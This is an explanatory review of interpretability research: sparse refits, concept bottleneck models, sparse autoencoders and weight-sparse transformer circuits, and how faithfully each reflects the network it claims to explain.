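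Other results suggest the two models differ. Wong and colleagues edited film reviews by replacing a positive word that activated one of the layer's features with a word that had the opposite effect on that feature, for example "likable" with "irritating". This changed the sparse model's answer 73.1% of the time and the dense model's 52.2%. They also edited photographs by adding patterns that people had identified as spurious, such as water for the class "snorkel". These edits consistently changed the sparse model's prediction but only sometimes changed the dense model's.

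Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two models work alike. The two ImageNet models have accuracies of 74.03% and 72.24%, so they could both be right on as few as 46% of the images. They probably agree far more often than that, since they share their features. Agreement on individual images would be a better measure of their similarity than accuracy.

The toxicity result did carry over to the original model, even though inspecting the dense layer would hardly have revealed it. Wong and colleagues also suggest that the order in which features enter the regularisation path may reflect their importance in the original network, because the early features look more closely related to the class. That makes the early features sensible to use, but it does not show that the dense layer depends on them.

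A sparse refit is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model. A hypothesis that passes, as the one about "christianity" did, is informative even if the refit is wrong about other features. But a feature's absence from the sparse layer is poor evidence that the original model doesn't use it.

### Making the sparse network the final product

One way around the objection is to use the sparse model instead of the original, rather than to explain the original. But it is hard to keep the model accurate when the layer is very sparse. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) limited each ImageNet class to five features, on the grounds that people can only consider a few things at once. With that limit, refitting only the final layer with Wong and colleagues' solver gave just 58.0% accuracy.

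Their own method also retrains the rest of the network. It first chooses 50 of the 2,048 features and assigns exactly five to each class, with every weight either 0 or 1. It favours features that correlate with their assigned classes and penalises features that resemble each other. No two classes may have the same five features, but 50 features can form more than two million sets of five. The
 network is then trained further with these assignments fixed, so that its features adapt to them.

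The table compares this model with two earlier ones of the same kind and a successor from *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Features per class | Features in total | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 76.1% |
| Final layer refitted | 5 | 1,627 | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 5 | 50 | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 5 | 50 | 74.3% |
| QPM | 5 | 50 | 74.2% |
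| CHiQPM | 5 | 50 | 75.3% |

Retraining the network recovers almost all of the lost accuracy. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the same design to a visual foundation model, a large network trained for general use.

With so few features, people can compare classes directly. In QPM, the Rottweiler and the Doberman share four features and differ only in the one for the head. This suggests the model should have trouble telling them apart when the head is out of view, and it did misclassify a Doberman as a Rottweiler in such a photograph.

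The explanation is exact for the final layer, because the model computes its answer only from the listed features. But it reveals even less about the original network than a simple refit does, because the internal features have changed as well. A short list also doesn't show what each feature responds to, and Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that a single feature may still respond to several unrelated things.

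### Named concepts

A concept bottleneck model tries to solve this by adding a layer of named concepts, such as "red eye" or "yellow belly", between the network's features and its final layer. The final layer uses only the concept scores. Many recent versions make the final layer sparse, so each prediction depends on only a few concepts.

The names may mean less than they appear to. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that a dense final layer can do well even if the concepts are random combinations of the network's features. Suppose the network has two features, f₁ and f₂, and the "concepts" are f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. Half their sum is f₁ and half their difference is f₂, so the final layer can recover everything the network knew. In general, with d features and k random concepts, the average squared error in imitating a linear classifier with weights w is at most

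v(1 − k/d)‖w‖²,

where v is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The error reaches zero when k equals d.

Sparsity limits this, because a final layer that uses five concepts per class cannot combine thousands of them. On ImageNet, random concepts reached 41.5% accuracy at five per class, compared with 73.2% for Srivastava and colleagues' model. On a set of 200 bird species, however, random concepts reached 68.9%, compared with 75.8% for their model and 53.5% for an earlier model whose concepts had real names. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) found that a stronger sparsity penalty generally lowers the accuracy of random concepts but cannot prevent a class from using concepts meant for other classes.

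Srivastava and colleagues also repeated the test of top features on the birds. Keeping only the five largest weights per class changed 0.12% of their model's predictions. A small change was almost guaranteed, since the model used five weights per class on average. The same restriction changed 49% to 98% of predictions in three models without a limit on the number of concepts, so a list of those models' top five concepts would be a poor explanation.

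A sparse final layer doesn't explain a model's predictions if the concept scores already encode the class. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found this problem in VLG-CBM. Its labelling process looks for each concept only in images of the classes the concept is supposed to describe. If "yellow belly" is labelled only in pictures of goldfinches, a detector can learn to recognise goldfinches instead of yellow bellies. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, the model came close to the original network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction.

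Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, using artificial images whose true colour, shape and texture are known. They trained one set of concept detectors on images that looked very different from those in the task. A final layer fitted to these detectors' scores was 100% accurate, but when they replaced it with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, such as "red, striped and square", accuracy fell to 21%. With detectors trained on labels from an automatic object detector, it fell to 4%, compared with 3% for guessing. The fitted layer had learned to compensate for scores that did not match the concepts they were named after.

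### Choosing concepts from the original network

Two recent methods take their concepts from the original network instead of from a list of words. De Santis and colleagues extract them with a sparse autoencoder, use a language model to name them and label example images, and train new detectors on those labels. They then fit the final layer with Wong and colleagues' solver. On ImageNet, the resulting model was 72.18% accurate, compared with 76.15% for the original. About five concepts accounted for at least 95% of each class score. In their tests on birds, models that used random words as concepts still scored far above chance, and they matched models that used the real concepts once each prediction could draw on ten or more.

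*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the different-model objection more directly. Its method selects concepts that explain the original model's outputs, whereas Wong and colleagues' refit is trained to predict the labels. In each round, the method finds the examples on which the current sparse model differs most from the original, and then finds the parts of those examples that only the original relies on. It then adds whichever concept active in those parts best explains the remaining difference.

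In the cow example, the original's score is shape plus twice the ground, because the 20 ground features have a total weight of 2. The score's covariance is 2.9 with the ground and 2.8 with shape, so a method that fits this score picks the ground first, whereas the refit to the labels never picked it.

Across six image datasets and two text datasets, AnyBottle came close to the original model's accuracy while using fewer concepts than comparable methods. But its last step trains the final layer on the true labels, so the weights can still differ from the original's even if the selected concepts are right. Stammer and colleagues warn that a concept with a sensible name may track a spurious correlation, and recommend that a person check the few dozen concepts that remain.

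## Do sparse encodings of a network's activations find the features it uses?

A list of the neurons that a final layer uses is hard to interpret if each neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for very many nearly perpendicular directions, so features interfere little with each other as long as few are active at once. But each neuron then contributes to many features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests that a language model's activations at the word "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

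Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features. Grass has the direction (1, 0), snow (0, 1) and horns (0.6, 0.8). A photograph that shows only horns produces the activations (0.6, 0.8), but so does one with grass at strength 0.6 and snow at strength 0.8. Sparse coding selects the explanation with fewer features, which is horns. This is a sensible guess if features are rarely active together.

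Sparse coding comes from neuroscience. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and angle. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained an algorithm to describe patches of natural images as sums of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. The learned patterns resembled the edges these cells respond to. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) extended the idea to dictionaries with more patterns than the input has dimensions, as superposition requires.

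Sparse coding is harder than the lasso because it has to learn the features as well as their coefficients, whereas the lasso starts with known features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary for a network's activations. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list z, with one number for each latent, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

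z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the two b terms are learned offsets. In the L1 version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The columns of W_dec need a fixed length. Otherwise, halving z and doubling W_dec could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The same kind of rescaling can lower a penalty on a network's first layer.

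*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a TopK version instead. It keeps the k largest entries of z, sets the rest to zero and minimises only the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The researcher therefore chooses the number of active latents directly.

Suppose the offsets in the three-feature example are zero and the encoder and decoder both use the true directions. The table shows each latent's score before TopK.

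| Photograph shows | Activations | Grass | Snow | Horns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Snow | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Horns | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps the right latent each time and reconstructs the activations exactly. An L1 autoencoder can use negative offsets to set the weaker scores to zero, but the penalty also shrinks the correct one, and the same shrinkage causes most of the lasso's mistakes. When only the horns latent is active, with value z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. At λ = 0.2, z is 0.9 instead of 1.

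Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of the computing power, so even an autoencoder this large missed much of what the model was using.

### The loss does not ask for the true features

An autoencoder's loss measures how accurately and how sparsely it reconstructs the activations, but not whether its latents match the network's own features. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case of unlimited latents, an autoencoder could assign one to every possible list of activations. It would then reconstruct perfectly with a single active latent and reveal nothing about the network.

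*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose the features for a cow's shape and for grass have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 1. Two separate latents have an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activations at strength √2, for a penalty of only 1.41λ.

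The two features do not have to occur together every time. In the photographs, 95% of cows stand on grass. If the autoencoder can use only one latent per photograph, and we ignore sand, a pure shape latent misses the grass in 95% of cow photographs, so its average squared error is 0.95. The halfway latent makes no error on those photographs and a squared error of ½ on the other 5%, which averages to 0.025. Training would strongly favour the halfway latent. A researcher would probably label it "cow", although half of it is the spurious feature.

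Proofs that sparse autoencoders recover the true features depend on specific assumptions about the data, such as extreme sparsity, according to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026). Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested recovery on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The features were active independently, about 20 at a time, and each autoencoder had the right number of latents and the right average number active.

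When some features were much more common than others, all four designs tested explained 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none, though their reconstructions were similar in quality. How well a dictionary reconstructs activations is therefore poor evidence of whether it contains the right features.

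### Too few active latents

An autoencoder's L0 is its average number of active latents. Researchers usually treat it as a free choice between sparser descriptions and better reconstructions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a right value, and that setting it lower makes the autoencoder learn wrong features.

Their smallest experiment used five features with perpendicular directions. Each was active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, A, was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features perfectly. The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8, which is possible with a BatchTopK autoencoder because it keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of inputs. Training started from the correct solution but moved away from it. The latents for the other four features each acquired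 a positive component of A, but no component of one another.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the same four latents gained a negative component of A. Negative correlations are common in language because most topics do not occur together. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

A larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11 shows why this happens. With L0 set to 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one with exactly the right features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. A researcher comparing the two by reconstruction would therefore reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Setting L0 too high also mixes features, but in their experiments many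 latents stayed correct.

Nobody knows the true L0 in a real language model, so they propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents. This similarity is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical or opposite ones. The average is higher when many latents contain pieces of the same features, because their directions are more similar. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0.

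Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few latents to detect a concept also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, even those trained on larger models, so they conclude that most are too sparse.

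They advise training autoencoders at several values of L0, using the similarity measure to rule out values that are clearly too low, and checking the rest on a practical task if one is available. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it during training also worked on the artificial data, while starting too low left many latents permanently wrong. The measure is not precise enough to determine the best L0, because its curve for Gemma is nearly flat over a wide range. There may not be a single right value either, since an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

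A sparse autoencoder can fail even with the right L0, as BatchTopK did when Korznikov and colleagues tested it. One likely reason is that they packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, whereas the features in the *Sparse but Wrong* experiments described above did not overlap.

### A larger test with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes the artificial data more realistic. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Some features are correlated, and some can be active only when a broader one is (for example, "golden retriever" requires "dog"). All the features are linear directions, as sparse autoencoders assume.

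The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and gives it an F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. A perfect score is 1, and no autoencoder design averaged more than about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained on the same activations with the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders did not separate cleanly.

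Matryoshka, the design with the best F1 score, reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them best, but its latents were poor. As the researchers packed the features more tightly, its latents got worse even though its reconstructions improved.

Logistic regression had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the features to look for. The autoencoders also had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. The benchmark's creators chose these numbers because, they argue, real language models have more features than any autoencoder has latents. They conclude that the bottleneck is the methods, not the assumption that features are linear directions. The results show that the methods fail even when this assumption holds, but the assumption could still be false for real networks and cause further errors there.

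### Random dictionaries also score well

For real networks, researchers have to test sparse encodings indirectly, by measuring how well the latents reconstruct the activations, how easily a language model can describe the latents, how well the latents detect concepts, and whether editing them changes the output as expected. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether these tests can distinguish a learned dictionary from a largely random one.

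In one experiment, autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B had to keep each latent's direction close to a random starting point. The best of these baselines scored nearly as well as normal autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for ease of description, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing.

However, "close" is a fairly loose limit here. Each direction only needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, so these latents could learn a good deal. When the directions were fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and explained variance was 0.58 instead of 0.85. Learning therefore affects the scores, but a high score does not show that the latents are the network's own features.

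Fixed random directions did almost as well as learned ones at detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues explain that when there are tens of thousands of latents, for almost any concept, some will match it by chance.

Disagreement between training runs is another reason for doubt. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that two runs on the same data cannot both have recovered the true features if they learn different dictionaries.

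### The sparse-probing case study

If latents correspond to real concepts, they should make those concepts easier to detect, especially when training data is scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

For each task, they ran the texts through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded its activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). They passed these through a sparse autoencoder and picked the latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them. They then trained a logistic regression probe with an L1 penalty on those latents. For comparison, they trained five standard kinds of classifier, including ordinary logistic regression, directly on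 the activations.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5. They chose a method for each task using validation data, and tested whether including latent probes among the options improved the results on new test data. Comparing the best of many latent probes with a single ordinary probe would have been unfair, because some latent probe would win by luck.

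With plenty of data, this procedure chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Latent probes did not meaningfully improve average performance when data was scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, they also did not help when some training labels were wrong.

They also generalized worse to texts that differed from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, because it responded mainly to the English phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not reflect this limitation.

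Earlier work had found a small advantage for latent probes that combine information from every token, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not. Their every-token latent probes beat ordinary last-token probes on only 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% for last-token latent probes. When the ordinary probes could also use every token, the every-token latent probes beat them on 8.7% of tasks.

Failure at probing does not prove that the latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the true features might give a probe only a small advantage, since logistic regression can already find a useful direction in the activations. *SynthSAEBench* only partly supports this explanation, because ordinary probes did very well there but the latents were also measurably imperfect.

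### Finding spurious features in the data

The latents did reveal problems in some of the datasets. On the task of telling human writing from ChatGPT text, a single latent reached an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the texts and found that the AI-generated ones more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. This difference is a spurious feature because it comes from how the dataset was prepared.

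Another latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output often differed from the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. Many of the sentences where they differed were in fact ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

An ordinary probe could have led to both discoveries. When the researchers ran the logistic regression probe for AI-generated text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they ran this check after learning from the latent what to expect. They also note that a probe gives only one direction, which may combine several cues that an autoencoder can list separately.

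The full-stop latent shows that a classifier trained on this dataset could learn to use full stops as a shortcut for judging who wrote a text. We can't conclude from this that Gemma itself does so, since nobody asked it to judge authorship.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that results like these do not count against the best use of sparse autoencoders. In probing, the researcher already knows the concept and can collect examples of it, so a method trained on those examples has an advantage. The autoencoder's reconstruction also cannot contain more information than the original activations. When steering a model towards a chosen topic, the researcher again knows the concept in advance, and asking for it in the prompt works better.

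On this view, sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. To find out why some headlines attract more readers, for example, researchers can train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, select the latents that predict engagement, and have a language model describe them. Each description is a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests attract more readers". In a study that Peng and colleagues review, this approach produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and people rated them as more helpful.

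An unreliable latent does less harm in this setting because once researchers have a hypothesis, they can test it without the latent by labeling headlines for the concept directly. A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines may still lead them to the right hypothesis, though it would be a poor probe.

Whether a concept was known in advance explains much of the conflicting evidence, but not all of it. The full-stop cue was not known in advance, yet an ordinary probe also found it. A fair test would compare how many hidden cues each method reveals to people who do not know what the cues are.

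The headline example also concerns the headlines themselves, not the network that represents them. A latent can suggest a true hypothesis about the world even if the network never uses the corresponding feature. Peng and colleagues' other main example concerns a network. After a language model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", it had an active latent for "rabbit", the word it later used to end the next line. Interventions in the original study confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

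### Knockoffs for latents

Among thousands of latents, some will be associated with a label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs to limit these false discoveries. Knockoffs imitate the real features but add no information about the label.

The experiment used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The autoencoder had 32,768 latents, too many to estimate all their correlations, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of them. If its assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries on average.

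One of those assumptions is doubtful. The method generates knockoffs as if the latents followed a normal distribution, but a sparse latent is exactly zero on many inputs. One of the selected latents was active on only 5.2% of inputs, while a knockoff made this way would be nonzero on practically all of them. The two are easy to tell apart, so they lack the exchangeability that the guarantee requires.

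Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal, but the method does not show this, because it can miss useful features that are strongly correlated with others. Enkhbayar also calls the latents with the most negative scores misleading, but useless features often get negative scores by chance.

Even with perfect knockoffs, selecting a latent would only indicate that it carries information about the label that the other latents don't. Enkhbayar notes that this does not make the latent causally important to the model.

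### A latent can predict the label without being used

A network's activations contain a lot of information that its later layers don't use, and an autoencoder has to reconstruct all of it. Suppose the cow classifier has a neuron that is 1 for photographs with grass and −1 for those without, but no later layer uses it. An autoencoder may well learn a latent for this neuron. The latent would predict the label with 95% accuracy, but ablating it would not change the classifier's output.

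Researchers therefore need to change a latent and measure the effect on the output. Replacing the activations with an edited reconstruction confuses two effects, because it also discards everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a way to avoid this. If z is the original list of latent values and z′ the edited one, the new activations are

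x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z).

This changes only the chosen latents and keeps the reconstruction error as it was.

A successful edit can still be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit works by a route the network does not normally use. For example, the cow classifier could have a second neuron that is always 0 on real photographs, although the output would rise or fall with it if it changed. A latent could then point halfway between the two neurons, in the direction (1, 1)/√2.

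A photograph with grass has the activations (1, 0), and one without has (−1, 0). Their components along the latent's direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2. If an experimenter replaces the grass photograph's component with the other's, its activations change from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the output falls by 1. This fall doesn't show that the classifier uses grass, because the edit moved the information about grass into the second neuron, which no real photograph activates.

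Comparing the edited activations with real ones would reveal the problem in this example because (0, −1) never occurs naturally. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend making other edits of the same size, using replacement values that occur naturally, and testing whether the proposed path through the later layers carries the effect.

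## What becomes readable when most of a network's weights are zero?

Tracing a feature's path through the later layers of an ordinary network is hard because nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. A connection's size is also a poor guide to its importance. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer model whose strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, and other connections outweigh this one, so someone reading only the weights could wrongly conclude that the model predicts "utions" after "IN".

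In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero. This makes the studied network itself sparse, which a sparse autoencoder does not do. Having few connections also discourages superposition, because spreading one concept over many neurons requires many connections.

### Training with few weights

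The models are transformers, the standard design for language models, trained to predict the next token of Python code. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is a channel. Its layers read from some channels and write to others. MLP layers consist of ordinary neurons and process each token separately, while attention layers copy information from one token to another.

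Each training step has two parts:

1. Adjust all the weights in the usual way to reduce the prediction error.
2. In every weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

The share of weights that are nonzero starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models it ends at about 1 in 1,000, so a matrix with a million weights has about 1,000 nonzero ones. A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again if an adjustment makes it large enough.

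This method directly fixes the number of nonzero weights (their L0), with no penalty to tune. Gao and colleagues also tried the random switches of Louizos, Welling and Kingma, which gave slightly higher prediction errors at every level of sparsity. They added a milder limit on activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero. They kept a table with a score for every pair of consecutive tokens dense, so the sparse weights don't need to encode common pairs.

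### Pruning to a circuit

Even a sparse model has too many weights to read one by one, so the researchers looked for the circuit, the part of the model that performs a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string.

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, or a single channel at a point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning algorithm gives every node a switch, and switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. The algorithm then minimises

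error on the task + λ(number of nodes left on).

This is another L0 penalty. Because the count changes in jumps, the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. For most comparisons, the circuit had to reach a task loss of 0.15, the same as giving the right token a probability of about 86% every time.

Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than those in a dense model with the same error on the training data. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

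Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

### How the model closes a string

A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it opened with. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe in full.

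Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects the mark. The other is positive for double and negative for single, so it records the type.

An attention head in a later layer then copies the type to the end of the string. An attention head compares a number from the current token, the query, with a number from each earlier token, the key. The better they match, the more of that token's value the head copies. In this circuit the query is nearly constant, the key comes from the detector neuron, and the value comes from the type neuron. The head therefore finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

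Because the key picks out one token, the distance to the opening mark matters little. Suppose the match has a score of 10 at the quotation mark and 0 at every other token. An attention head weights each token by the exponential of its score, so among n tokens the quotation mark gets a share of

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1).

That is 99.8% for 50 tokens and still 98.9% for 250.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found such a circuit by following the edges, without examples of the task. Some of the circuit's nodes also keep the same meaning across all the training data. One is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere.

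### A bracket counter that does not count

Another task is to close a list in Python. The number of closing brackets needed depends on how many lists are open. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one, and a nested list may need two.

The circuit's main steps, which a simplified diagram shows with 7 nodes and 4 edges, are:

1. A channel becomes active at every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages that channel over all the tokens so far. Its query is close to zero, so it gives every token the same weight.
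3. A head in a later layer compares the average with a threshold. Above the threshold, it raises the score of the double closing bracket.

By taking this average, the circuit measures the share of tokens that are opening brackets, rather than the depth of the list. This gives two predictions about when the model will fail, which the table illustrates with made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.075.

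| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Share | Brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment containing "[" | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two (wrong) |

Both predictions were correct. A code comment with stray opening brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets. The model closed long nested lists with only one bracket, and these errors followed the decline in the averaged channel. The long-list test used the complete model, so pruning did not cause the failure. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

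This is a shortcut, because the share of opening brackets correlates with the list's depth in short lists but not in long ones. An ordinary test on code like the training data might include few lists long enough to expose it. The researchers learned from the circuit which inputs to try, so they didn't have to guess the spurious feature in advance.

Gao and colleagues observed that dense models fail on the same inputs, but this is weaker evidence about how those models work internally. The failures are consistent with the averaging mechanism, but other mechanisms that spread attention over a long list could also produce them.

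The bracket circuit was also harder to isolate than the string circuit. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They interpreted three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

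### Can pruning create a circuit that the model does not use?

The pruning algorithm searches for any set of nodes that solves the task, and removing nodes changes what the remaining ones do together. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tests whether this can produce misleading circuits.

Drori trained small two-layer models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two language tasks, though the advantage was smaller and less consistent on a third. Drori then tested the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task that no sensible language model would perform. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes, compared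 with about ten for the normal task of choosing between "he" and "she".

A reply to Drori's post suggests how this can happen. Suppose two neurons are both 1 for male names and 0 for female names. When active, one adds 5 to the score of "is" and the other subtracts 5, so their effects cancel. If pruning fixes the second neuron at its average of 0.5, that neuron always subtracts 2.5. The circuit then raises the score of "is" by 2.5 for male names and lowers it by 2.5 for female names, while in the full model the two neurons leave the score unchanged for both.

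Another experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The second method fails when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model still gave the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that was almost always wrong. These circuits used a shortcut that the full model did not rely on.

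Some nodes also had a different role in the circuit than in the full model. In one circuit, a node that responded to male names before pruning responded to female names afterward.

Part of the problem may be normalisation, a step in which a transformer rescales its activations. Pruning leaves the activations smaller, so this step magnifies them more, and a few nodes can appear sufficient when the full model relies on many. When Drori kept the scaling as it was in the full model, the circuits became much larger. These larger circuits generalised better in one model but worse in another.

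Not all of these results carry over to the OpenAI circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later judged that setting them to their average values might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues used averages and checked their descriptions by editing individual nodes, although they acknowledge that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. Drori criticizes the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training is useful. The criticism does mean that a small circuit that solves its task is only a hypothesis about the full model. The bracket circuit has better support than most because it predicted the full model's errors on new inputs.

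### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, asked whether a short description is enough to predict when a single weight matters across all of a model's ordinary text, rather than on a chosen task.

For each nonzero weight, they set it to zero and found the places where the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at these places and proposed up to 100 rules in Python code, such as "the current token is a number". To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule was true. The share of the damage that this repaired is the recovery, r. They also restored the weight only where the rule was false, which gives the inverse, v. The score is

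min(r, 1 − v).

Suppose removing a weight raises the prediction error by 0.0010. Restoring the weight only on tokens where the rule is true cuts this increase to 0.0001, so r is 0.9. Restoring it only on the other tokens cuts the increase to 0.0009, so v is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A random rule that is true for 40% of tokens would score about 0.4. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and was true for no more than half of the tokens.

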